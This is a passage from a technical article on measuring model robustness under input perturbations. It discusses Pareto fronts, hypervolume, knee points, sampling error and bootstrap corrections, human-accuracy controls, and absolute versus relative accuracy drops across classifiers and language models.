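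A common rule places the reference point automatically. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) takes the worst value of each score on the front and moves a tenth of that score's range beyond it. In the example, this puts the reference point at a fidelity of 0.395 and a degradation of −0.031, and gives an area of 0.116. The rule was designed for comparing search algorithms on the same problem. It suits robustness testing less well because the reference point depends on the most damaged configuration on the front and would usually differ between models.

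The choice of reference point can reverse a comparison. Li and colleagues compare a set of two extreme solutions with a set of four moderate ones. With a nearby reference point, the moderate set scores higher, 19 to 11, but with a more distant one, the extreme set scores higher, 96 to 94. They note that researchers have not agreed on a general rule for choosing the point.

The fidelity from which area is measured can change which classifier looks weaker. Suppose one classifier's front contains, besides O, only a drop of 0.20 at a fidelity of 0.90, and another's contains only a drop of 0.40 at a fidelity of 0.50. Measured from a fidelity of 0, the areas are 0.18 and 0.20, so the second classifier looks slightly weaker. Measured from 0.40, they are 0.10 and 0.04, so the first looks much weaker.

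Unlike dominance, area depends on the scale of the scores. If a tester divides δ by the model's own largest drop, the area in the example becomes 0.708, and it would still be 0.708 if every drop were half as large. A tester who wants hypervolume to reflect the severity of a weakness should keep δ in percentage points or divide it by the same number for every model.

### Knee points

A tester can look for a knee point instead of summarising the whole front. At a knee point, a small gain on one score requires a large loss on the other. Li and colleagues note that software engineers often prefer knee points when they can't say how much each objective matters.

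The knee of a front has several definitions. *Balancing the exploration-exploitation trade-off in active learning for surrogate model-based reliability analysis* (2025) rescales both scores to between 0 and 1, draws a straight line between the two ends of the front, and selects the point farthest from that line. In the example, the line runs from O to H, and the knee is G, at a distance of 0.16. The next-farthest points, F and D, are about 0.06 away.

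*Pareto sensitivity, most-changing sub-fronts, and knee solutions* (2025) calculates the most each member could gain on one score per unit lost on the other by moving to another solution, and selects the member for which this ratio is smallest. This also selects G. Moving from G to H loses 0.25 in fidelity for an extra drop of 0.07, and moving from G to F gains only 0.04 in fidelity but halves the drop. *Knee Point Identification Based on Trade-Off Utility* (2020) compares solutions in pairs and calls a solution a knee if no other solution beats it.

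A robustness tester could sensibly start inspecting images at G, because the worst-drop curve doubles there. But the line depends on the ends of the front, which can change. If the tester excludes H because its inputs are too damaged, the line runs from O to G, and all the other members lie on the side with lower scores. F is now the farthest point from the line, but it is the opposite of a knee, since losing just 0.04 in fidelity would double its drop. A tester who uses the distance method should count only points on the outer side of the line and accept that some fronts have no knee.

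### Spread

Spread measures how evenly the members are distributed along the front. Li and colleagues give the usual formula, called Δ:

Δ = (e₁ + e₂ + the sum of |dᵢ − d̄|) / (e₁ + e₂ + (n − 1) d̄).

Here n is the number of members, dᵢ is the distance between one member and the next, and d̄ is the average of these distances. The terms e₁ and e₂ are the distances from the ends of the set to the ends of the true front, so they are zero for an exact front. A value of 0 means the members are evenly spaced and reach both ends.

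With both scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the example's front has a Δ of 0.48. If a search misses A and D and finds only O, C, F, G and H, the members are more evenly spaced and Δ improves to 0.19. But the tester has lost information, because without D the worst drop at a fidelity of 0.85 appears to be 0.06 instead of 0.11. Hypervolume from (0, 0) correctly gets worse, falling from 0.220 to 0.213.

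Even spacing between the points on a front has little to do with robustness. The gaps on an exact front depend on the model and the perturbations, and a large gap may be where performance collapses. Even spacing is a reasonable goal for someone who wants a varied set of options to choose from.

*Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* (2023) repeated earlier experiments on driver-assistance systems and industrial control models and found hypervolume more reliable than spread. It warns that such measures may not relate directly to the purpose of a test, so testers need to justify their choice of measure. It also finds spread most meaningful for sets of equal size. Of TESTNAV's eight fronts, only the two for Tiny-ImageNet are equal in size.

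## How sampling error changes the front

A test set is a sample of the inputs a model could receive, so each measured δ is an estimate. The same configuration would cause a slightly different drop on another 1,000 images. Under the dominance rule, a lead of one image counts as a real difference, so some configurations reach the front by luck and others miss it.

### Standard errors of δ

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as random draws from a much larger pool. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured pass rate and the rate in the whole pool. For a pass rate p on N items it is

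SE = √(p(1 − p) / N).

| Pass rate | Items | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 164, as in HumanEval | 2.3 points |
| 0.80 | 1,000, as in QQP | 1.3 points |
| 0.80 | 10,000, as in Tiny-ImageNet | 0.4 points |

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, so a measured pass rate of 0.10 on HumanEval is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.15.

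The clean and perturbed scores come from the same items, so some of the error in δ cancels. Suppose a configuration makes the code model fail 24 of the 38 HumanEval problems it solved before and solve two new ones. The drop is 13.4 points, with a standard error of 2.9. If the two scores came from separate sets of 164 problems, the standard error would be about 4.0.

Random perturbations add a second source of error, because a new run would put the typos in different places. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) makes a similar distinction between noise from the choice of questions and noise from a model's varying answers. Only the second kind shrinks when the tester repeats the run on the same questions. In Miller's example, where the items' average scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a second run cuts the variance by a third, and no number of runs can cut it by more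 than two thirds.

### F against D

In the nine-configuration example, D has higher fidelity than F, so F is on the front only because its drop of 0.12 exceeds D's 0.11. On 1,000 images, that difference is 10 images.

The clean score cancels when the tester subtracts one drop from the other, which leaves only the images whose outcome differs between D and F. Suppose there are 60 of them. The classifier gets 35 right under D and wrong under F, and 25 the other way round. Miller's paired formula, designed for two models on the same questions, also works for one model under two configurations:

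SE = √(60/1,000 − (10/1,000)²) / √1,000 ≈ 0.8 points.

F's lead of 1.0 point therefore has a 95% interval from about −0.5 to 2.5. If D and F were equally harmful, a split at least as uneven as 35 to 25 would occur about a quarter of the time. If five of the 35 images had counted for D instead, F would not be on the front.

The figure of 60 is assumed, and the tester should replace it with the actual count. Wang's rule of thumb for pairs of language models would give about 170 differing images here and a standard error of 1.3 points, but two configurations of one model probably agree more often than two different models do.

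If outcomes for D and F differ on 6% of images, the tester would need about 4,700 images for an 80% chance of detecting a true one-point difference. Testing D and F on separate images would take about 26,500 images for each.

### Why the worst-drop curve is too high

The worst-drop curve g(τ) takes the largest of many noisy estimates. That value is always at least as high as the estimate for the truly worst configuration. Since that estimate is correct on average, g(τ) is too high on average. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (van Hasselt, 2013) proves that the bias disappears only if the truly worst configuration always has the highest estimate.

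The bias is largest when many configurations are equally harmful. The table shows its approximate size in percentage points if any two of these configurations differ in 6% of outcomes.

| Test items | 10 equally harmful configurations | 100 equally harmful configurations |
|---|---|---|
| 164 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Setting negative drops to zero adds another upward bias. Suppose a perturbation is harmless on average but changes 60 outcomes in 1,000 at random. Its measured drop is positive about half the time, and averages 0.3 points once negative values are set to zero. If its fidelity is very high, few configurations can dominate it, so it can easily reach the front as a candidate weakness.

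Model leaderboards have the same problem because they also report the best of many noisy scores. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the top score among 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, was 0.9 points too high. Across 14 benchmarks, its estimates range from 0.09 to 3.86 points. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) also finds a consistent upward bias when developers tune a system and report the winning version's own score. TESTNAV compares far more configurations than the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard has models, but the configurations' errors are probably more alike, which reduces the bias.

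### Measuring again on other items

A tester can remove the upward bias by choosing the worst configuration on some items and measuring it on others:

1. Divide the test items at random into two halves.
2. On the first half, find the configuration with the largest drop among those with a fidelity of at least τ.
3. Measure that configuration's drop on the second half.
4. Swap the halves, repeat, and average the two results.

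*Valuing Winners* (2026) notes that splitting the data widens the confidence interval, and that swapping the halves recovers some of the lost precision. Splitting 1,000 items into halves of 500 raises the standard error for an accuracy of 0.80 from 1.3 to 1.8 percentage points.

On average, the new estimate is at or below the true worst drop, because the configuration picked using the first half may not be the worst one. Van Hasselt shows that this downward bias can exceed the upward bias it replaces. He cites an experiment in which a classifier's true error rate was 50%. Reporting the lowest error among many settings gave 41.7%, while separating selection from measurement gave 54.2%. A tester can report both versions of g(τ), because on average the true value lies between them.

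Splitting the items also shows which members of the front stay on it when measured on new data. In *Mind the Gap*, Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022) scored the settings of a machine-learning model on precision and recall. They found the front on one part of the data and measured its members again on another, where some members dominated others. They calculated an optimistic hypervolume from the members that did best on the new data and a pessimistic one from those that did worst.

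| Settings tried | Hypervolume on the selection data | Optimistic, new data | Pessimistic, new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.643 | 0.627 | 0.606 |
| 500 | 0.656 | 0.638 | 0.572 |

Trying more settings improved the front on the data used for selection but made the pessimistic result worse. An exhaustive robustness test carries a similar risk, because every extra configuration is another chance for a lucky score. *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (2022) gives a theoretical version of this problem, in which a front computed from a sample can approximate every truly optimal solution but may also contain solutions close to a truly optimal one on only some of the scores.

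Checking every member of a front takes many significance tests, and each one can produce a false positive. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models and found that six uncorrected tests produced at least one false positive 19% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. In real results from six models, five of the 15 pairs appeared to differ before correction, but only three did afterward.

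The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. A 27-member front has 26 pairs of neighbours, so the threshold falls from 0.05 to about 0.002. Comparing all pairs of TESTNAV's configurations would make the threshold impractically strict. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) reduces the number of tests by finding the front on one part of the data and testing only its members on the other.

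### How often a configuration reaches the front

The bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary between test sets by resampling the one the tester has. For a Pareto front, it works as follows:

1. Make a table with one row per test item and one column per configuration, and record whether the model was right.
2. Draw N rows at random with replacement, so that some items appear several times and others not at all.
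3. Recalculate δ and ρ for every configuration and find the front.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and report how often each configuration is on the front.

Resampling requires no further runs of the model. Each image's row of results must stay whole, because a hard image tends to be hard under many configurations. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) likewise resamples whole questions instead of individual paraphrases, and the Python library *evalci* (2026) can do the same for groups of related items. For KID, repeated images make each set look more similar to itself. Drawing smaller subsets without replacement avoids this.

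The ordinary bootstrap can fail when scores are tied or nearly tied, which is common on a front. Xu and colleagues therefore draw fewer items in each resample than the test set contains. For SWE-bench Verified they draw N^0.9 items, a rule that would give 501 for a test set of 1,000, but they know of no universal rule for choosing the exponent. They report how often each model takes each rank. A tester can count how often each model is on the front in the same way, although their mathematical guarantees apply only to rankings.

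The table gives approximate results for the four closest cases in the example, assuming that 60 outcomes differ in each close comparison and that fidelity stays fixed.

| Configuration | Lead over the highest drop at higher fidelity | On the front, drawing 1,000 | On the front, drawing 501 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 images | 99% | 96% |
| B | −10 images | 9% | 15% |
| E | −20 images | under 1% | 3% |
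| F | 10 images | 89% | 79% |

The other five configurations are on the front in almost every resample. These percentages are best treated as a ranking of how secure each member's place is. F's 89% is not the probability that F truly belongs on the front, because each resample adds new noise to scores that already contain some.

The tester can use the same resamples to correct the worst-drop curve. In each resample, the tester finds the configuration with the largest drop at a fidelity of at least τ and subtracts its original drop from its resampled drop. The tester then averages these differences, multiplies the average by √(m/N), where m is the number of items drawn, and subtracts the result from g(τ). This method adapts a formula from Xu and colleagues, whose correction reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 to 0.73 points in leaderboard tests on held-out tasks.

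### Dominance with a tolerance

A simpler approach is to ignore differences that are too small to measure. *Probe-then-Commit Multi-Objective Bandits* (2026) calls an option ε-Pareto optimal if no other option beats it by at least ε on every score. In the example, ε = 0.015 is reasonable because it is about twice the paired standard error. A no longer rules out B, since A's drop is only 0.01 larger than B's. D still rules out E, so eight configurations remain.

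This rule keeps configurations that may have missed the front by chance. To find the secure members, the tester can go through the configurations from highest to lowest fidelity and keep one only if its drop exceeds that of the last one kept by more than 0.015. The tester can then report O, A, C, D, G and H as secure and B and F as uncertain.

Unlike ordinary dominance, a tolerance depends on the units of the scores. A tester who rescales δ has to rescale the tolerance too, and may need a different tolerance for ρ.

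### Sampling until the front is clear

Testing every configuration on every item wastes effort on configurations that are clearly dominated. Researchers treat avoiding this waste as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which trying an option, or arm, gives a noisy result. In a robustness test, each arm would be a configuration, and trying it would mean running it on one randomly chosen item.

The method in *Sequential Learning of the Pareto Front for Multi-objective Bandits* by Crepon, Garivier and Koolen (2025) samples until it can identify the whole Pareto set with a required level of confidence. *Probe-then-Commit* allows a tolerance ε, and the number of samples it needs grows with 1/ε², so halving the tolerance takes about four times as many samples.

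*Constrained Pareto Set Identification with Bandit Feedback* (Kone, Kaufmann and Richert, 2025) presents a method for finding the front among options that meet set limits, such as a minimum on each score. Robustness testers could use it to require a minimum fidelity. The method needs far fewer samples than first finding the acceptable options and then the front among them.

*Bandit Pareto Set Identification in a Multi-Output Linear Model* (2025) assumes that each option's scores are a linear function of its known features, so results for one option help predict others. Severity levels could serve as features, but perturbations that interact would break the assumption unless the tester added features for their combinations.

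These methods fit robustness testing imperfectly. KID has no score for a single image, and standard bandit methods sample each option separately, which loses the advantage of pairing. The test set is also fixed, so once D and F have been evaluated on all 1,000 images, further sampling can reduce only the noise from random perturbations.

### TESTNAV's fixed front

Arif and colleagues ran each search in TESTNAV with ten random seeds and plotted the standard deviation of its recall. The seeds change the order in which the search tests configurations, but not the exhaustive front. The paper calls this front the "fixed ground truth" and gives no confidence intervals for it or for the scores used to compute it. In *TESTIFAI*, Arif and colleagues use the binomial variance p(1 − p)/N to test whether perturbations act independently, but they still describe the results of testing every configuration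 as "exact".

A fixed front is a fair way to compare search methods on the same data, but it is weaker evidence about the model, especially on HumanEval. Two configurations on HumanEval must differ on at least six problems, all in the same direction, to reach the usual 5% significance level, even without correction for multiple tests. Neighbouring members of the chrF front differ by at most two problems on average, so most of those differences can't be significant.

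The Tiny-ImageNet fronts are probably more reliable. With 10,000 images and 6% of outcomes differing, the paired standard error is about 0.24 points, so a difference of half a point would be barely detectable. If Arif and colleagues kept the result for each image, they could calculate, without running the classifier again, how often each of the 27 members of the SSIM front stays on it.

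## Telling a weak model from a damaged input

Arif and colleagues reason that a model has a real weakness if it fails on inputs that stay close to the originals. Their argument concerns single inputs, but δ and ρ describe a whole test set. A configuration that scores high on both therefore exposes a real weakness only if the perturbation left the correct answers unchanged and the inputs on which the model failed stayed close to their originals.

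### What the averages hide

Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 clean images right and 790 of the perturbed ones, so δ is 0.11. The perturbation leaves 800 images with an SSIM of 0.95 and 200 with an SSIM of 0.25, for an average of 0.81, which looks fairly high. The table shows two ways the 110 extra failures could be distributed.

| Images | SSIM | Right before | Right after, case 1 | Right after, case 2 |
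|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.95 | 720 | 720 | 632 |
| 200 | 0.25 | 180 | 70 | 158 |
| All 1,000 | 0.81 | 900 | 790 | 790 |

In case 1, the classifier loses no accuracy on the well-preserved images, and all 110 failures are on the ruined ones. In case 2, it misclassifies about 12% of the images it had got right, regardless of their condition, which would be a real weakness. Both cases have the same δ and ρ, so neither the Pareto front nor the worst-drop curve distinguishes them. Brightness changes, for example, can ruin some images while leaving others well preserved.

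Occasionally the averages are enough. Since no image can have an SSIM above 1, the share of images at or below some value t is at most

(1 − ρ) / (1 − t).

A drop larger than this must include failures on better-preserved images. If ρ is 0.95 and t is 0.5, at most 10% of images can have an SSIM of 0.5 or less, so a drop of 15 points means that at least 5% of the images are failures with an SSIM above 0.5. Few configurations pass this test, and none of the nine in the blur and noise example does at t = 0.5. G, for instance, would need a drop of more than 0.60 but has only 0.24. The formula also requires the raw average, so it doesn't work with TESTNAV's rescaled scores.

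It is better to keep the results for each input:

1. Take every input that the model got right before the perturbation.
2. Record the input's own fidelity and whether the model still gets it right.
3. Group the inputs by fidelity and plot the share of new failures in each group.

In case 1, the plot shows a new-failure rate of 0% at an SSIM of 0.95 and 61% at 0.25. In case 2, the rate is 12% at both. The tester doesn't have to run the model again, and SSIM, BERTScore and chrF can all score one input at a time.

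A tester can't make this plot with KID, because KID has no value for a single image. The tester could calculate KID for the 110 failing images as a group, but the estimate would be noisy and would again mix readable images with ruined ones. Comparing each image's network features with those of its original avoids the problem, and so do PROBE's separate fronts for each image.

Arif and colleagues print one Tiny-ImageNet photograph under every configuration on the SSIM and KID fronts, so that readers can judge the damage. However, the δ and ρ beside each picture are computed over the whole test set, so a reader can't tell whether the classifier failed on that picture. They report no human ratings of the perturbed inputs.

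### When the correct answer changes

Even at high fidelity, a perturbation such as a bad synonym can change the correct answer, so that the tester records a right answer as a failure. Such cases can make up a large share of the failures even when they are rare in the test set. Suppose a perturbation changes the correct answer to 20 of 1,000 questions, and the model gives the new correct answer to all 20. It makes 49 new mistakes on the other 980. The 20 changed questions are 2% of the test set but 29% of the 69 recorded failures. A search for large performance drops will also tend to favour the configurations that change the correct answer most often.

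Robust Pass makes the problem worse, because a model gets credit only if it succeeds on all five perturbed versions of a prompt. If 10% of perturbed prompts described a different program, about 41% of problems would have at least one such prompt among their five versions. The true share of such prompts is probably well below the 10% of pairs that ReCode's annotators didn't rate as exactly preserved, since a prompt can become less clear and still describe the same program. But even if the share were 2%, about 10% of problems would be affected.

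Researchers have studied the same problem in test generators, which alter or create images until a classifier gets them wrong. In *SINVAD*, Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020) argued that a generator should search only among plausible images, because developers can't easily tell whether a failure on an unrealistic image matters or how to fix it. Their tool uses a neural network trained on real images to keep its test images realistic.

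In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) tested this tool and four others with 220 human assessors. Two people saw each image and chose the class it showed, or said that it showed none. For SINVAD's 100 house-number images, the two assessors agreed that 67 were recognisable and 7 were not, and they disagreed on the rest. Only 9% of the 67 recognisable images still showed the original digit, a 5, so people confirmed about six of the 100 supposed failures. Most of the other recognisable images showed a different digit, which the classifier may well have read correctly.

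Tools that alter pixels directly are closer to TESTNAV's image perturbations. On handwritten digits, people found the original label preserved in 92% of recognisable images from DeepXplore and 99% of those from DLFuzz. On house numbers, the figures were 79% for DeepXplore and 50% for DLFuzz, although DLFuzz adds only slight noise. The house-number images are small and low-resolution, and can be hard to read even before perturbation, so testers should have people label the clean originals too.

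Riccio and Tonella also tried two automatic validators, which accept an image if it resembles the classifier's training data. The validators agreed with people 78% of the time. On black-and-white house numbers from the tool DeepJanus, one validator accepted none and the other 1%, while people recognised 61%. An image can be readable without resembling typical data, which is another reason not to rely on KID alone.

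In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) repeated the exercise with 364 people and three kinds of image generator, this time including diffusion models, which build an image by gradually removing noise. The table adds up their results for all three kinds and for small and large alterations.

| Task | Images that fooled the classifier | Recognisable to both assessors | Also showed the intended class |
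|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 338 | 203 (60%) | 103 (30%) |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 379 | 132 (35%) | 54 (14%) |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 351 | 173 (49%) | 84 (24%) |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 371 | 320 (86%) | 149 (40%) |
| ImageNet, pizza | 380 | 349 (92%) | 244 (64%) |
| Total | 1,819 | 1,177 (65%) | 634 (35%) |

People confirmed only about a third of these failures. The rest include images on which the two assessors disagreed, so not all of them were invalid. The figures also don't apply directly to TESTNAV's photographs, because an image generator can draw a different object, while blur and noise mostly hide the one that is there. The risk of changing the content is greater for TESTNAV's synonym replacements.

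### Human accuracy as a control

For blur and noise, the question is instead whether anyone could still recognise the object. Shen and colleagues ran the most extensive human comparison, recruiting 7,718 people through a crowdsourcing site. They tested 14 perturbations: four kinds of noise, six kinds of blur, brightness, frost, and two kinds of colour change. Participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds, then chose one of 16 categories, such as "dog" or "boat". No one saw the same photograph twice, whether clean or perturbed. After removing participants who failed the checks, the researchers had about 70,000 answers for perturbed images and 50,000 for clean ones.

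They measured the visual change v in each image as 1 minus its VIF score, so a higher v means more damage. They then plotted accuracy against v for people and for 21 neural networks, and smoothed each set of results into a curve that can only fall as v rises. The area under each curve is the average accuracy over the whole range of v, with every value of v counting equally.

If h(v) is the human curve and m(v) the model's, their two indices are

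HMRI = 1 − ∫ max(h(v) − m(v), 0) dv / ∫ h(v) dv,

MRSI = ∫ max(m(v) − h(v), 0) dv / ∫ m(v) dv,

with all integrals running from 0 to 1. HMRI, the Human-Relative Model Robustness Index, is 1 if the model does at least as well as people at every amount of damage. MRSI, the Model Robustness Superiority Index, is above 0 if the model beats people anywhere. Suppose people average 0.80, and a model trails them by an area of 0.10 on mild damage but leads by 0.02 on severe damage. The model then averages 0.72, its HMRI is 0.88 and its MRSI is 0.03. Comparing only the averages would let the lead on nearly unreadable images make up for part of the deficit on readable ones.

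No network reached an HMRI of 1 for accuracy under Gaussian noise. The best three overtook people only when v exceeded 0.85, where people could make out very little. The gap was largest for blur. On glass blur, one of TESTNAV's perturbations, a standard ResNet-50 averaged 0.47 and had an HMRI of 0.57, which implies that people averaged about 0.82. The network therefore made most of its errors on images that people could typically still recognise. Fine-tuning on about 12,000 training images raised its average to 0.65 and its HMRI to 0.77, which is further evidence that part of the problem lay in the network.

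The human curves fell slowly at first and then steeply after a turning point, which came at a v of about 0.8 for uniform noise. A turning point like this would be a much better minimum for acceptable fidelity than an arbitrary SSIM of 0.70.

A tester needs images from the whole range to find it. ImageNet-C's five severity levels covered at most 59% of the range, whereas Shen and colleagues' test sets covered between 59% and 100%. ImageNet-C had almost no Gaussian-noise images with a v below 0.5, where failures would be most informative about the model.

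These networks are now old, so the results don't show how current models compare with people. The human curves should remain useful for longer, but they cover only one perturbation at a time, and most configurations on TESTNAV's fronts combine several. The short viewing time probably also lowered people's accuracy.

### Newer human comparisons

Networks do much better in more recent experiments. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tested 19 people in a laboratory on six artificial distortions, such as covering a photograph with stickers or rebuilding it as a mosaic of other pictures. Together, the participants completed 11,400 trials, with 2.5 seconds to view each image. The best network tested matched or beat the best person on most distortions, but people did better on the strongest version of one that redraws the picture in bent vertical lines.

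People's failure to recognize an image therefore doesn't prove that the answer has disappeared from it. To test this, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large network on other photographs with the same distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 81% on mosaics and from 25% to 67% on images with stickers. Enough information remained for a network to learn from, though probably through cues that people don't rely on. A tester should therefore say whether a "surviving" answer must be readable by a person, which is the stricter standard here, or only recoverable by a specially trained network.

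Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, use human accuracy itself as the measure of damage. They re-analysed earlier experiments with 65 combinations of distortion type and strength, each tested on four people. Their score is

(average logit accuracy on distorted images − average on clean images) / standard deviation on clean images,

where the logit of an accuracy p is log(p / (1 − p)). People did better than chance in 54 of the 65 conditions. Xu and colleagues exclude the conditions in which people could only guess, because comparing a network's errors with random human errors is uninformative. A tester could use the same score as ρ, which would put blur and noise on a common human scale.

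They also compared errors image by image. Two people were generally more likely to fail on the same images than a person and a network were. If damage to the images explained all of the networks' failures, the networks should mostly fail on the same images as people. At moderate distortion strengths, people who got an image wrong often chose the same wrong label, so even plain distortions must sometimes have made one object look like another instead of just hiding it.

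The highest severity level doesn't always ruin an input. *AVROBUSTBENCH* (2025), a benchmark for models that use both video and sound, reports human accuracy of about 89% on 30 clips at severity level 5. The researchers picked the clips by hand, so this result is weak evidence about the benchmark as a whole, but it is a reason to check level 5 before discarding it.

Human checks would be practical for TESTNAV. Rating 100 images from each of the 27 configurations on the SSIM front, with two people per image, would take 5,400 judgements, less than half the number of trials in LAION-C. The sample should mix images that the model newly fails with images that it still gets right, without telling the raters which is which. The tester could then report a confirmed drop, which counts only the new failures where raters can still identify the object. If D causes 110 new failures in 1,000 images and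 raters can identify the object in 40 of those 110, the confirmed drop is 4 percentage points instead of 11.

### Inputs that people can't read either

One objection to this human standard is that deployed systems also have to handle bad inputs. A car's camera will meet fog and glare whether or not a person could recognise the objects in its pictures. *Know What You do not Know* (2025), a study of models that answer questions about images, similarly notes that models are likely to encounter common corruptions in practice.

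The objection is sound if the perturbation completely hides the correct answer without changing it. A pedestrian hidden by fog is still there, and missing them is dangerous even if a human driver would have missed them too. The objection doesn't apply if the perturbation changes the correct answer, because a model that correctly answers the altered question hasn't failed, however often such questions occur.

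When an input is unreadable, the best response is often to admit uncertainty, so accuracy is the wrong measure. *Know What You do not Know* therefore checks whether a model's stated confidence falls with its accuracy as the damage increases. In one example, a model placed a photograph in Kyoto when the image was clearer and at Lake Como when it was more damaged, but its stated confidence never fell below 60%.

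TESTNAV's δ can't distinguish hesitant wrong answers from confident ones, because both lower accuracy equally. A tester who cares about fog or glare should keep the configurations whose inputs people can't read, but report them separately and count the model's high-confidence wrong answers. How much weight to give that count depends on how often the system will receive such inputs, which neither δ nor ρ measures.

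## Comparing models and finding what the curve leaves out

Input fidelity (ρ) depends only on the inputs, so two models tested on the same perturbed files have the same ρ for every configuration and can differ only in performance degradation (δ). On a plot of ρ against δ, changing the model moves each configuration only along the δ axis.

The tester has to reuse the same perturbed files for the second model, because new random typos or noise would change both scores slightly. δ should stay in percentage points, as with hypervolume. TESTNAV tests only one model on each benchmark, so it offers no such comparison.

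### Curves that cross

Suppose a tester runs a second classifier under the same nine configurations of blur and noise. The second classifier's clean accuracy is 0.60, compared with 0.90 for the first. Its performance degrades less under noise but more under blur.

| Configuration | Perturbation | ρ | δ, first classifier | δ, second classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | none | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| A | blur 1 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
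| B | noise 1 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| C | blur 2 | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| D | blur 1, noise 1 | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| E | noise 2 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| F | blur 3 | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| G | blur 1, noise 2 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| H | blur 3, noise 2 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.27 |

The next table gives the worst-drop curve g(τ) for both, first in accuracy lost and then as a share of clean accuracy.

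| Minimum fidelity τ | First, g(τ) | Second, g(τ) | First, share lost | Second, share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 2% | 7% |
| 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 12% | 15% |
| 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 13% | 28% |
| 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 27% | 28% |
| 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 34% | 45% |

The accuracy-loss curves cross three times, so a tester could make either classifier look more robust by choosing the fidelity threshold after seeing the results. Agreeing on a fidelity range in advance prevents this, but two summaries of the same range can still rank the classifiers differently. Averaged over fidelities from 0.70 to 1, the worst drop is 6.7 points for the first classifier and 7.4 for the second, but at 0.70 the first loses 24 points and the second 17.

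The drops compared at a single threshold can also come from different perturbations. At τ = 0.85, the first classifier's worst drop comes from D and the second's from C. Comparing δ for each configuration is more informative because it shows that the second classifier does worse under every level of blur alone but better under strong noise and every combination.

If the tester searched for the fronts instead of measuring every configuration, the tester should run both models on every configuration that either search found. Reusing one model's search results to test another can be misleading. For example, perturbations that PROBE found for one screw detector made another look nearly immune.

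Curves also cross in practice. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) compares image classifiers under adversarial attack, in which an algorithm looks for a small change to each image that makes the model fail. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 test images that each of three classifiers got wrong, under three limits on how much any pixel value could change.

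| Largest change | Adversarial training | Robust loss (KW) | Margin-based training (MMR-UNIV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| 4/255 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| 8/255 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.91 |

Adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked images, gives the best result of the three at the smallest limit and the worst at the largest. Risse and colleagues checked 22 conference papers and found that 12 reported only one limit.

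### Absolute and relative drops

Absolute drops in accuracy can make a poor model look robust, because δ can't exceed clean accuracy and a model that guesses at random loses almost no accuracy. Dividing δ by clean accuracy corrects for this. In the example, the second classifier then does worse at all five thresholds, and the two curves no longer cross.

*LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports that paraphrasing the harder half of ARC, a set of school science questions, lowered two language models' accuracy by 0.06 to 0.07. Qwen2.5-7B started at 0.89 and Mistral-7B at 0.75, so Qwen lost less than 8% of its clean accuracy and Mistral at least 8%, although their absolute drops were nearly equal. The difference in relative loss is small, and a single result like this would be weak evidence that Mistral is less robust.

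Relative drops also need to be corrected for chance when guessing would score fairly well. QQP has only two possible answers, so guessing would get half right if the classes were balanced. RoBERTa's accuracy could then fall from 91.2% to 50%, no better than guessing, yet the relative drop would be only 45%. Dividing the drop by the 41.2 points RoBERTa originally scored above chance would give 100%.

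Dividing by the clean error rate has the opposite bias. If two models each lose ten points, one going from 10% to 20% errors doubles its error rate, while one going from 40% to 50% increases it by a quarter. The absolute drop is more useful to someone who has to handle the extra mistakes, while the relative drop is better for judging how much of its ability a model keeps. Reporting clean accuracy next to δ lets readers calculate both.

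### Current language models

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) compares eight language models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. It alters the questions with typos and other word-level changes, padding such as extra newlines or quotation marks, added context, and paraphrases. For each group of perturbations, it takes the largest drop on each benchmark and averages the six drops. The table shows these averages, in percentage points, for five of the models and three of the groups.

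| Model | Word-level changes | Padding | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

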